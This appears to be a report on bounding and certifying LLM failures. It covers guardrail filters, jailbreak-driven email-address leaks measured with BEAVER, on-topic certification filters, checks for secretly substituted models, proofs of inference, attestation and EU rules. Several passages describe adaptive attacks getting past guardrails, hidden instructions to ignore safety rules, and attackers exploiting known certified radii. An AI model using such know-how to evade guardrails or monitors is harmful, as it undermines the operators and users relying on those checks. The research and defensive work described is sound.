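Families of attacks are harder to choose because attackers adapt. Jawad and colleagues tested this by letting an attacker try up to 100 variations of each attack. With CRISP's strictest instructions and GPT-4o mini as the guardrail, at most 7% of attacks ever got through. With instructions from an ordinary prompt optimiser, 80% got through within 40 tries. The certificate doesn't cover either figure, because it applies only if the attacks are independent and come from the same source as the test data.

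### Errors by the judge

The bound covers how often the judge reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bias detector for the BOLD sentences with the majority view of three human annotators on 490 pairs of replies. The detector and the annotators agreed on 76% of pairs. When the detector reported bias, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but it flagged only half of the pairs they considered biased. These figures imply that the annotators saw bias in about 45% of the pairs and the detector in about 24%. The true shares of unbiased pairs are therefore probably lower than those in the table, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge.

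If the firm knows that its judge catches at least half of all failures, it can double the bound to account for the failures the judge misses. Three hundred pairs without a reported failure then give an upper bound of about 2%. But the judge's catch rate is estimated from a sample, and it may be lower for the firm's mail than for that sample.

False alarms matter more as real failures become rarer. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good replies will flag about six in 300 even if the model never fails, and the upper bound will be about 4%. Yeon and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts matched people's on 93% of 200 outcomes, and correcting the errors they found moved their main bounds by at most five percentage points. A five-point shift hardly matters when the bound is 20%, but it is five times the size of a 1% bound.

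Some tests need no judge. For example, to measure how often changing "Mr" to "Mrs" changes the label from urgent to routine, the firm can compare the two labels directly.

### Harms too rare to sample

By the 3/n rule, it takes about three million clean replies to show that a harm occurs in less than one reply in a million. Even when one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 will contain no dangerous replies 74% of the time.

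In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for rare harms instead of waiting for them to appear. They study the replies a model might give to a single prompt. These replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch.

The method first compares the model's internal values for harmful and harmless replies, and uses the difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. It then adds up the original model's probabilities for the harmful replies it finds. Since the search may miss some, the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply.

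Suppose the search finds three dangerous replies with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in ten million. The model has at least a 7 in ten million chance of giving a dangerous reply to that prompt. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 1.4 million replies on average to find one. The bound holds even if the steering works badly, because steering affects only which replies the search examines. The bound also needs no confidence level, because it is a sum of known probabilities.

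This answers only half of the objection. A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but a firm that wants reassurance needs an upper bound, and failing to find harmful replies doesn't provide one. The method also needs the model's internal values, so a customer of a closed service can't use it.

BEAVER, which Suresh and colleagues published in 2025, bounds the probability above and below using only token probabilities. It requires a rule whose violation later text cannot undo, such as "Never reveal an email address."

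Suppose BEAVER has explored part of the tree for one prompt. Replies that ended without revealing an address have a total probability of 0.70, and openings that already contain one have a total of 0.12. The remaining 0.18 belongs to unfinished branches that may or may not reveal an address. The chance of revealing an address is therefore between 0.12 and 0.30, and further exploration narrows the range.

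In the *Lumos* experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues combined BEAVER with sampling. They took ten prompts based on emails from the energy company Enron, put 50 random jailbreaks in front of each, and ran BEAVER on every resulting prompt. For Qwen3 with four billion parameters, the lower and upper bounds on the chance of keeping addresses private averaged 52% and 76%, so the chance of a leak averaged at least 24%. When they instead sampled one reply per prompt and counted how many kept addresses private, the bounds were 94% and 99%.

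They attribute the gap to the sampling settings. The sampled replies came from the model's default settings, while BEAVER covers every reply the model could generate. Customers who use the defaults should therefore expect a rate closer to the sampled figure, and BEAVER's figure is more relevant to a provider who lets customers change the settings.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

The methods described so far cover a random prompt or one particular prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter meant to keep a service on its permitted subject. Its guarantee covers all prompts, including jailbreaks not yet invented.

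The filter, called VALID, uses a second, much smaller language model, the guide, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the service's model answers prompt x with the text y, let G(y) be the probability that the guide would write y, and let N be the number of tokens in y. The system draws an answer y from the service's model and accepts it only if

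L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y).

The number k sets how much more likely, per token, an answer may be under the service's model than under the guide. If the answer fails this test, the system draws another. After T failures, it declines to answer.

The proof is short. Consider any answer y and any prompt x, and suppose first that the system makes only one draw. If the inequality fails, the filter blocks y, and the chance that the user sees it is zero. If the inequality holds, the chance that the user sees y is L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) G(y). The same limit therefore applies in both cases. With up to T draws, the chances add up to at most

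T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this expression, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

Suppose the firm sets k = 3, which allows a factor of eight per token, and T = 1. The table shows two ten-token replies.

| | "Turn off the gas and open the windows" | A tip on evading tax |
|---|---|---|
| Service's model, average probability per token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guide, average probability per token | 0.1 | 0.001 |
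| Ratio per token | 5 | 500 |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Limit for every prompt | 0.8^10, or 0.11 | 0.008^10, or 10^-21 |

A jailbreak makes the tax tip more likely under the service's model, which raises the ratio further above eight. To get the tip past the filter, an attacker would have to find a prompt that lowers the tip's average probability to at most 0.008 per token, and the model would then almost never write it.

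The rule sets its limit per token because the ratio between the two models grows with length, even for good replies. A fixed limit on the whole ratio would either reject nearly all long replies or let through short ones that are off topic.

### Results for medicine, Shakespeare and computing news

Emde and colleagues tested the filter on medical questions, Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. For medicine, the service's model was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They took the off-topic answers from a general collection of questions with the medical ones removed.

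When k was set so that the filter rejected 10% of the on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a limit below 10^-10 for all three subjects. At the setting that best separated the two kinds of medical text, the filter rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of on-topic ones.

Stricter limits make the filter reject more on-topic answers. To keep the probability of every off-topic answer in the medical test set below 10^-5, the filter had to reject about 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the model alone scored 73.4%. When a question counted as correct only if the filter would also accept its reference answer, the score fell to 66.7% at a limit of 10^-5 and to 47.7% at 10^-10.

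The guide alone would be a poor chatbot, and it performed far worse than the full system in further tests. But it only has to tell medical text from other text, which a small model can do.

### One off-topic answer and all of them

The limit applies to each off-topic answer separately. It doesn't bound the total chance that the service goes off topic, which most buyers would want to know. A tip on evading tax can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the small probabilities of those wordings add up.

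In the firm's example, the limits for all ten-token off-topic replies add up to 8^10, or about a billion, times the guide's total chance of writing such a reply. To keep the sum below 1%, the guide would have to produce one less than once in about 100 billion attempts. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by sampling. Emde and colleagues say the full sum is impossible to compute, and instead report the highest limit over a finite list of off-topic answers.

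They suggest a limit of about 10^-9 for a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from this list per year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the limit is about right for any single answer on the list. For a list of 10,000 answers, it would allow about 3,000 off-topic answers a year in the worst case. The service would need a limit 10,000 times lower, which would reject more good answers.

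The proof works because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also causes mistakes. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing a tax report and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but the guide gives it the same probability in both cases. They suggest training the service's model to repeat the subject in its answers. A small guide also often can't distinguish a correct sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a medical chatbot could stay on its subject and still give harmful advice.

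### Who can run the filter

A customer could train the guide, but the filter also needs L(y|x), the probability that the service gives answer y to prompt x. GPT-6 Luna returns token probabilities when reasoning is switched off, so the customer could in principle run the filter on that model's replies. The reported probabilities would have to match the settings that produced the reply. If they were too low, the filter would accept answers it should reject, and the customer could not detect this from the replies alone.

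When the provider changes the model, the firm has to repeat its count over 300 prompts. The limit on off-topic answers still holds as long as the filter receives the new model's true probabilities, because it depends only on the guide, k and T. However, the number of good answers the filter rejects may change.

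## Checking that the certified model is the one that answers

A smoothing certificate, like a count over 300 prompts, describes the service as it was when the firm collected its data. The votes behind the certificate must be independent and come from one source, which may be random but must not change.

### A fixed lottery and a moving target

Suppose the provider sends 80% of the firm's requests to the large model it advertises and a random 20% to a small one. With 90% of the words masked, the large model labels 99% of the copies of the gas message "urgent" and the small one labels 70% "urgent". The overall share is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932, which gives a radius of five words. The label is stable and the certificate is valid, even though the customer isn't always getting the advertised model, because the odds of a request going to each model are fixed.

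If the provider sends everything to the small model the next day, the share falls to 0.70, which supports a radius of only two. A smaller shift may not invalidate a certificate. In the first worked example, the certificate for five words would still hold if the share fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

A firm that votes on each message as it arrives needs the model to stay fixed only for the seconds or minutes the vote takes, but a ProxC threshold or a cut-off for answer sets has to hold for months.

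### How one name can cover several sources

A provider can update a model, or the software around it, without changing its name. It can also reroute requests to a less busy variant when its servers are overloaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this practice may be well intentioned. A firm that certified at night and classified in the morning would then be using two different models. Providers can also save money with quantized models, which are copies that store each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Quantization preserves most of a model's abilities but slightly shifts its probabilities.

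Some caches reuse a reply for similar requests, which breaks the independence of the votes because one answer can count as many. If the 135 unanimous votes that gave a lower bound of 0.95 came from only five separate answers, the correct bound would be 0.25. A cache that matches only identical requests is harmless while its entries last, because it just keeps the model's answer to each copy the same.

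Even with fixed weights and software, results can vary with server load. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists batch shape among the things that change results. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change every later token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services that offered two open models, set to always pick the most likely token. No service's outputs exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models. The effect is probably small for a one-word label, since only inputs close to a tie can flip.

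### Which substitutions the tests caught

Cai and colleagues asked whether a customer could tell when a provider secretly serves a cheaper model. The table covers their own experiments and, for the first test, earlier results with the same kind of classifier.

| Test | Substitutions it can catch | Substitutions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | Another model family (98% accuracy), another size in the same family (about 80%) | 8-bit copies (49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing) |
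| Ask the model what it is | Another family, unless hidden instructions tell the model to claim a false name | Another size or precision (under 5% of answers reliable) |
| Compare the distribution of answers with a reference | 8-bit copies of larger models, if they supply all the answers | 8-bit copies of smaller models, or of larger ones that supply 20% of the answers |
| Compare benchmark scores | Clearly weaker models | Most 8-bit copies |
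| Compare token probabilities with a reference | 8-bit copies, in principle | Any substitution where the service hides the probabilities |

An 8-bit copy of a model is hard to catch because it scores almost the same as the original on benchmarks. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A provider that doesn't disclose the temperature can also blame a lower score on that setting.

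Cai and colleagues rate token probabilities as the strongest software test. In one passage they call the test reliable enough to detect quantization, but in another they call it "not sufficiently accurate" because the probabilities also vary with hardware and software.

A provider can also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Smoothing gives the firm some protection, because its real queries are masked fragments just like the test queries. The provider can easily recognise these fragments, but it can't tell which are tests and send only the rest to a cheaper model.

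### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the service only once. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model.

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations.
2. Send each prompt once to the service and 100 times to the trusted copy, with the same settings and at most 30 tokens per reply.
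3. Score every reply by how surprising its words are to the trusted copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply.
4. For each prompt, find the fraction of the copy's 100 scores that are below the service's score, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

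A four-token reply whose tokens rank first, first, fifth and first has a score of (0 + 0 + 1.61 + 0)/4 = 0.40. If 62 of the copy's replies score lower and none tie, the fraction is 0.62. When the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of the copy's replies, so the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce too many high or low fractions.

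The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n fractions sorted as r₁ to rₙ, it is

1/(12n) + Σ ((2i - 1)/(2n) - rᵢ)².

The terms in the sum compare each fraction with its place in a perfectly even spread. Four fractions of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give 0.02, while 0.62, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95 give 0.45. The auditor flags the service if identical models would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time.

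Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantized copy. The table gives the detection rate averaged over that range. The older test is the comparison of answer distributions from the previous table, with the same limit of 100 calls to the service.

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, older test | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, older test |
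|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral, 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |

The rank test is designed to flag about 5% of honest services, and it flagged the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma hardly more often than that, so it was useless for detecting them. When the provider had added hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, the test flagged the service 86% to 90% of the time on average.

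On real services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita, compared with 9% when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on another of their own graphics processors. The result for Gemma on Nebius was less clear, with 31% of trials flagged. For Mistral on Hugging Face, the older test flagged every trial and the rank test only 19%. The difference came from a missing space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored it, the older test's rate fell to 21%.

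These results show that the services behaved differently from the trusted copy, not that they used a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings such as temperature and default instructions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) therefore aims to ignore such changes. Its test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. That tolerance suits a customer worried about overpaying, but it is a drawback for a certificate, because a new temperature can shift the votes too.

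### When nobody outside has a copy

The rank test works only for models with public weights, because the auditor has to run the trusted copy. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this by asking questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. But a customer who buys directly from the developer has no second source to compare it with.

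The sorting firm could still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. If it saved 1,000 votes on the gas message when it computed the certificate, it could collect 1,000 more a month later. The comparison would detect a fall from 95% to 91%, about as much as the certificate can tolerate, in well over nine trials out of ten. This detects drift but can't establish which model the firm was originally querying.

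*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to check closed models with the provider's help. (This Zhang is not one of those behind Text-CRS and SelfDenoise.) The method, SUMMARK, uses the short reasoning summaries that some services show alongside an answer. A trusted auditor gets access to each model in advance and uses a secret key to assign it a set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. No two models share more than 30% of their sets. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour its own tokens when it writes summaries.

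To check a reply later, the auditor needs only the summary, the model's claimed name and the key. Suppose genuine summaries of a certain length contain 120 of the model's tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 75 is more than five standard deviations below average, so the auditor rejects it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. SUMMARK detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate on mathematics questions to 79%. A substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries escaped detection up to 63% of the time. Detection of 8-bit copies was above 90% for three of the models,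 but for the smallest it fell to 4% on programming questions.

The larger weakness is that SUMMARK checks the summary but not the answer. A provider could have a cheaper model produce the label and the genuine model write the summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out requires either some link between the label and the summary or attestation of the servers.

### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

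A proof of inference is a mathematical proof that particular weights turned a particular prompt into a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. Finding other weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds the proof one layer at a time. The provider fingerprints the values that pass between layers and proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. The customer checks every layer's proof and confirms that each layer's output fingerprint matches the next layer's input fingerprint.

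Random checks reduce the work of verification. To check that matrices A and B multiply to C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. In arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Current systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also work when the verifier can't see the weights.

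Creating the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Solberg's system, Sable, is near the fast end. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

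The largest model whose inference has been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proves it at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text as input.

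For the sorting firm, a certificate from 5,000 short votes uses about 675,000 tokens. At Sable's rate, proving them all would cost roughly $10.50 per message, compared with eight cents for the votes.

Proving a random sample of the votes would be much cheaper. The firm would collect all 5,000 labels and only then pick 75 for the provider to prove. If more than 4% of the labels differed from the committed model's, the chance that all 75 matched would be below 5%. The certificate would still hold with 4% of the labels wrong, and the 75 proofs would cost about 16 cents. The model must always give the same label to the same copy, since otherwise the provider could rerun it until it produced the label already sent.

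Both Sable and FlashProve have to replace floating-point arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which produces a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions. The firm would therefore have to collect its votes from the whole-number version. The advantage is that this version's results don't vary with server load.

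FlashProve-Next attempts to check the floating-point service itself by proving a random sample of its calculations and allowing for rounding. But at its default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass, a tolerance far too loose for single-word votes.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is enough for only four certificates if every vote has its own proof. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per request. This might be enough for a one-word label, but not for a letter to a customer.

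The proofs also stop at the edge of the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems for language models cover the transformer's computation and leave out the rest of the service, such as tools that the provider runs. (Neither this Wang nor the one behind *NanoZK* worked on CluCERT.)

With a closed model, customers also can't tell whether the committed weights are the ones the provider advertised. They can only tell that the weights haven't changed, which is what matters for a certificate.

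### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation relies on a processor's signature instead of a mathematical proof. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that encrypts its memory and blocks the operator's access. When the software starts, the processor measures it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

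Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could use this without revealing a closed model. The program that runs the model is public, so anyone can inspect it. It computes a fingerprint of the weights and ensures that a given model name always has the same fingerprint. It also creates its own encryption key inside the protected area, so customers can confirm that they are connected to the program and not to an intermediary.

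Confidential computing adds far less overhead than proofs do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. For a model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by about 1.5% on four B200 processors and about 3% on eight. With standard software, without their adjustments, the loss was 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software, but Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, also found losses of only 4% to 8% on the older H100. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

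The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip, which is a serious limitation when the customer suspects the provider, who has physical access to the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, cites two attacks from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a device between the processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract the secret that an early generation of AMD chips relied on for its signatures, and anyone with that secret could sign a false report.

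Even with attestation, the approved program can give slightly different results under different loads, so the firm should leave some margin in its certificates.

### Genuine answers that are unstable or wrong

Suppose the provider attaches a proof to every reply. The firm sends the message saying the heater "smells" of gas and gets "urgent", then sends the version with "reeks" and gets "routine". Both proofs are valid because the committed model gave both answers. Wang explicitly excludes adversarial examples from NanoZK's guarantee, and attestation doesn't address them either.

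Proofs and attestation do not detect the model's errors. If the model misreads every report of a gas leak, they will still confirm that its labels came from the certified model. They can also make a manager too confident, since "verified" beside a label is easy to read as "correct".

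## What a certificate entitles a user to believe and what the rules require

People can misread "certified", like "verified", as meaning that a model is secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness certificates do not yet make a model secure and can do harm if people trust them too much.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example only when the starting input is genuine and its label is correct. Researchers often describe the radius this way, and they usually know whether both conditions hold because they work with labeled test data. The sorting firm knows neither when a message arrives. Its certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest text with a different label, which could be the original version of a message that someone has already altered.

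### Four messages with the same certificate

Suppose four messages reach the firm, and each gets a certificate for five replaced words.

| Message | Label | Altered? | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a gas leak | urgent | no | yes |
| A report of a gas leak that the model misreads | routine | no | no |
| A report of a gas leak in which someone replaced two words | urgent | yes | yes |
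| A sales pitch in which the author replaced twelve words | urgent | yes | no |

The firm can't tell from the certificate which case applies. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate can exist for a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not show whether anyone attacked the input. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% of the votes. With 90% of the words masked, every message, attacked or not, would get a certificate for two words.

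Attacked texts may tend to have smaller radii, since an attacker who wants to make few changes will stop soon after the label flips. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb without a theoretical basis, and conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. But ordinary texts can lack certificates too. In the text experiment with ProxC, about 11% of ordinary news stories had no full certificate for even one word. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were an attack and no attack had a certificate, only about one in 108 uncertified messages would be an attack.

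### When the attack no longer matters

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that avoids much of this problem. If the received message's radius covers every change the attacker could have made, the original message gets the same label, as explained earlier, and the firm acts on that label. Otherwise, the firm abstains.

To beat this rule, an attacker has to replace at least six words, or at least eleven if the original also had a radius of five. If ten were enough, the text after five replacements would be within five words of both the original and the final version. It would then need both labels, which is impossible.

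Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the attacker cannot exceed the certified limit. It is harder to say whether a firm can know how much an attacker is able to change. Attackers have some reason to keep changes to a photograph small, because a person may notice large ones. That reason is weaker for email that nobody reads before the model does. Someone sending a sales pitch can replace twelve words with almost no effort, or write a new pitch, which leaves no legitimate original for the certificate to protect.

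A certificate also holds only if the attacker makes the kind of change it covers. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for how much protection can shrink when the attacker and the defender measure changes differently. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, a certificate that covers a total straight-line distance of 0.5 covers only about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. For text, inserting one word is enough to escape a masking certificate of any radius.

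Abstaining can also create a lot of manual work. In the same news experiment, the full certificate covered only 14.6% of stories at a radius of five, so a firm that acted only on those labels would have to send about six in seven stories to a person. Even when all the assumptions hold, the original and received messages may have the same wrong label.

### Who should see the radius

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found in tests on image classifiers that an attacker who knows the certified radii can find smaller successful changes than one who doesn't. The certificates were still valid, since the successful changes lay outside the certified radii. But because of this finding, the paper recommends treating radii and vote shares as highly confidential.

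The sorting firm could follow this advice by showing each radius to its managers and auditors but never to the sender. It could still publish the certified accuracy over a set of test messages, which doesn't reveal the radius for any particular text. But keeping the radii secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can rent the same model and may be able to guess the firm's instructions.

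In the 2025 paper, Cullen and colleagues also propose that firms treat a radius as one input to a wider risk assessment. The sorting firm might send a message to a person if the message has a small radius, comes from a new address and asks for money, even though none of these would be enough alone. They want researchers to report computing time, memory and how far queries can run in parallel, so that a buyer can compare methods. VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, already compares interval methods by running them on the same machines.

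Whether a radius is large also depends on how far apart real inputs are. A radius of two units around a photograph may contain every other genuine photograph or none of them, and Cullen and colleagues suggest mapping where real inputs lie before judging a radius's size. For the same purpose, the sorting firm can compare the radius with the fewest edits that should change the label, as suggested earlier.

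Their last proposal is open code with checked proofs, modeled on OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy (a method of publishing statistics without exposing individuals). Researchers in that field found that rounding errors in software could break guarantees that were correct in theory. Certificates for text have similar problems, such as the counting error that appears to add one word to RanMASK's radii.

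Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they fear that words such as "guarantee" will lead firms to neglect other defenses. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies turned into advertising. They don't measure how people behave after seeing a certificate.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not require robustness certificates. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, according to the current wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and some safety components of regulated products.

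The article's fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. The fifth covers attacks and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks but does not mention proofs or radii. A certificate could count as evidence of prevention, but so could the results of ordinary attack tests.

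Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness. A firm could therefore have to tell buyers how often its system's labels are correct, but not how many word changes it takes to flip one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions and says that earlier work had paid them little attention.

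The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the rented model might count as such a change.

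The European Parliament and Council added a second way to comply. A high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in that act.

Most systems that sort customer messages are probably not high-risk. Under the amended Act, a system used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, with an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A firm whose model determines how fast someone responds to a gas leak should therefore take legal advice.

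### Standards that recognise proofs

European standards will define what "appropriate" means. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft standard on attacks, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. Its clauses on adversarial testing include one on what the attacker knows, but none of its clause headings refers to proofs or certificates. According to its introduction, the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation, so a certificate might be acceptable as that other measure.

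The robustness standard is further behind. An earlier draft, listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS) as *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, covered accuracy and robustness together, and its comment period ended in January 2026. Germany's institute (DIN) now lists robustness as a separate part in its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, and work on that part began on 4 August 2026.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 does cover proofs. According to CEN-CENELEC's listing, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, it explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. It gives a methodology but does not require anyone to use proofs. European bodies considered adopting it, but the listing shows no progress after a review that closed in January 2023. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, does not list it among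 the major European AI standards.

Interval bounds are clearly a formal method. Randomized smoothing is harder to classify because it combines a proof with an estimate from samples. Another part of the same series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft, covers statistical methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The taxonomy discusses two certification methods, randomized smoothing and formal verification, among the defenses against adversarial examples. It is a reference work, so it does not require certificates.

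### Who supplies the evidence for a rented model

The AI Act puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the sorting system were high-risk, the sorting firm would be its provider and would have to show that the system complied, even though another company runs the model.

The model's supplier has duties too. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the firm and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. Failing to do so can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

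A separate rule applies when a firm turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not make this change.

None of this obliges a supplier to prove that its model is robust. The firm can compute a smoothing certificate itself, but it should use the written agreement to secure the conditions that the proof needs:

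- a fixed model version, with notice before any change to the model or the software around it
- a promise that the service does not reuse one answer for several similar requests
- a rate limit high enough for thousands of queries per message
- token probabilities, if the method uses them

Computing interval bounds would require the model's weights, which few suppliers of closed models are likely to offer. The agreement only has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a supplier could reasonably argue that certificates for large language models are not yet part of it. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as far from ready for everyday use.

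### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails include all the rules, filters and monitors meant to keep a system within its operator's policy. The proof does not rule out robustness certificates, because it concerns a different question.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In the 2025 manuscript, Vassilev imagines a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

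1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless opening sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
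4. Such a program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. Even a million takes only 20 bits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can never verify it.

Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length, and concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any guardrail.

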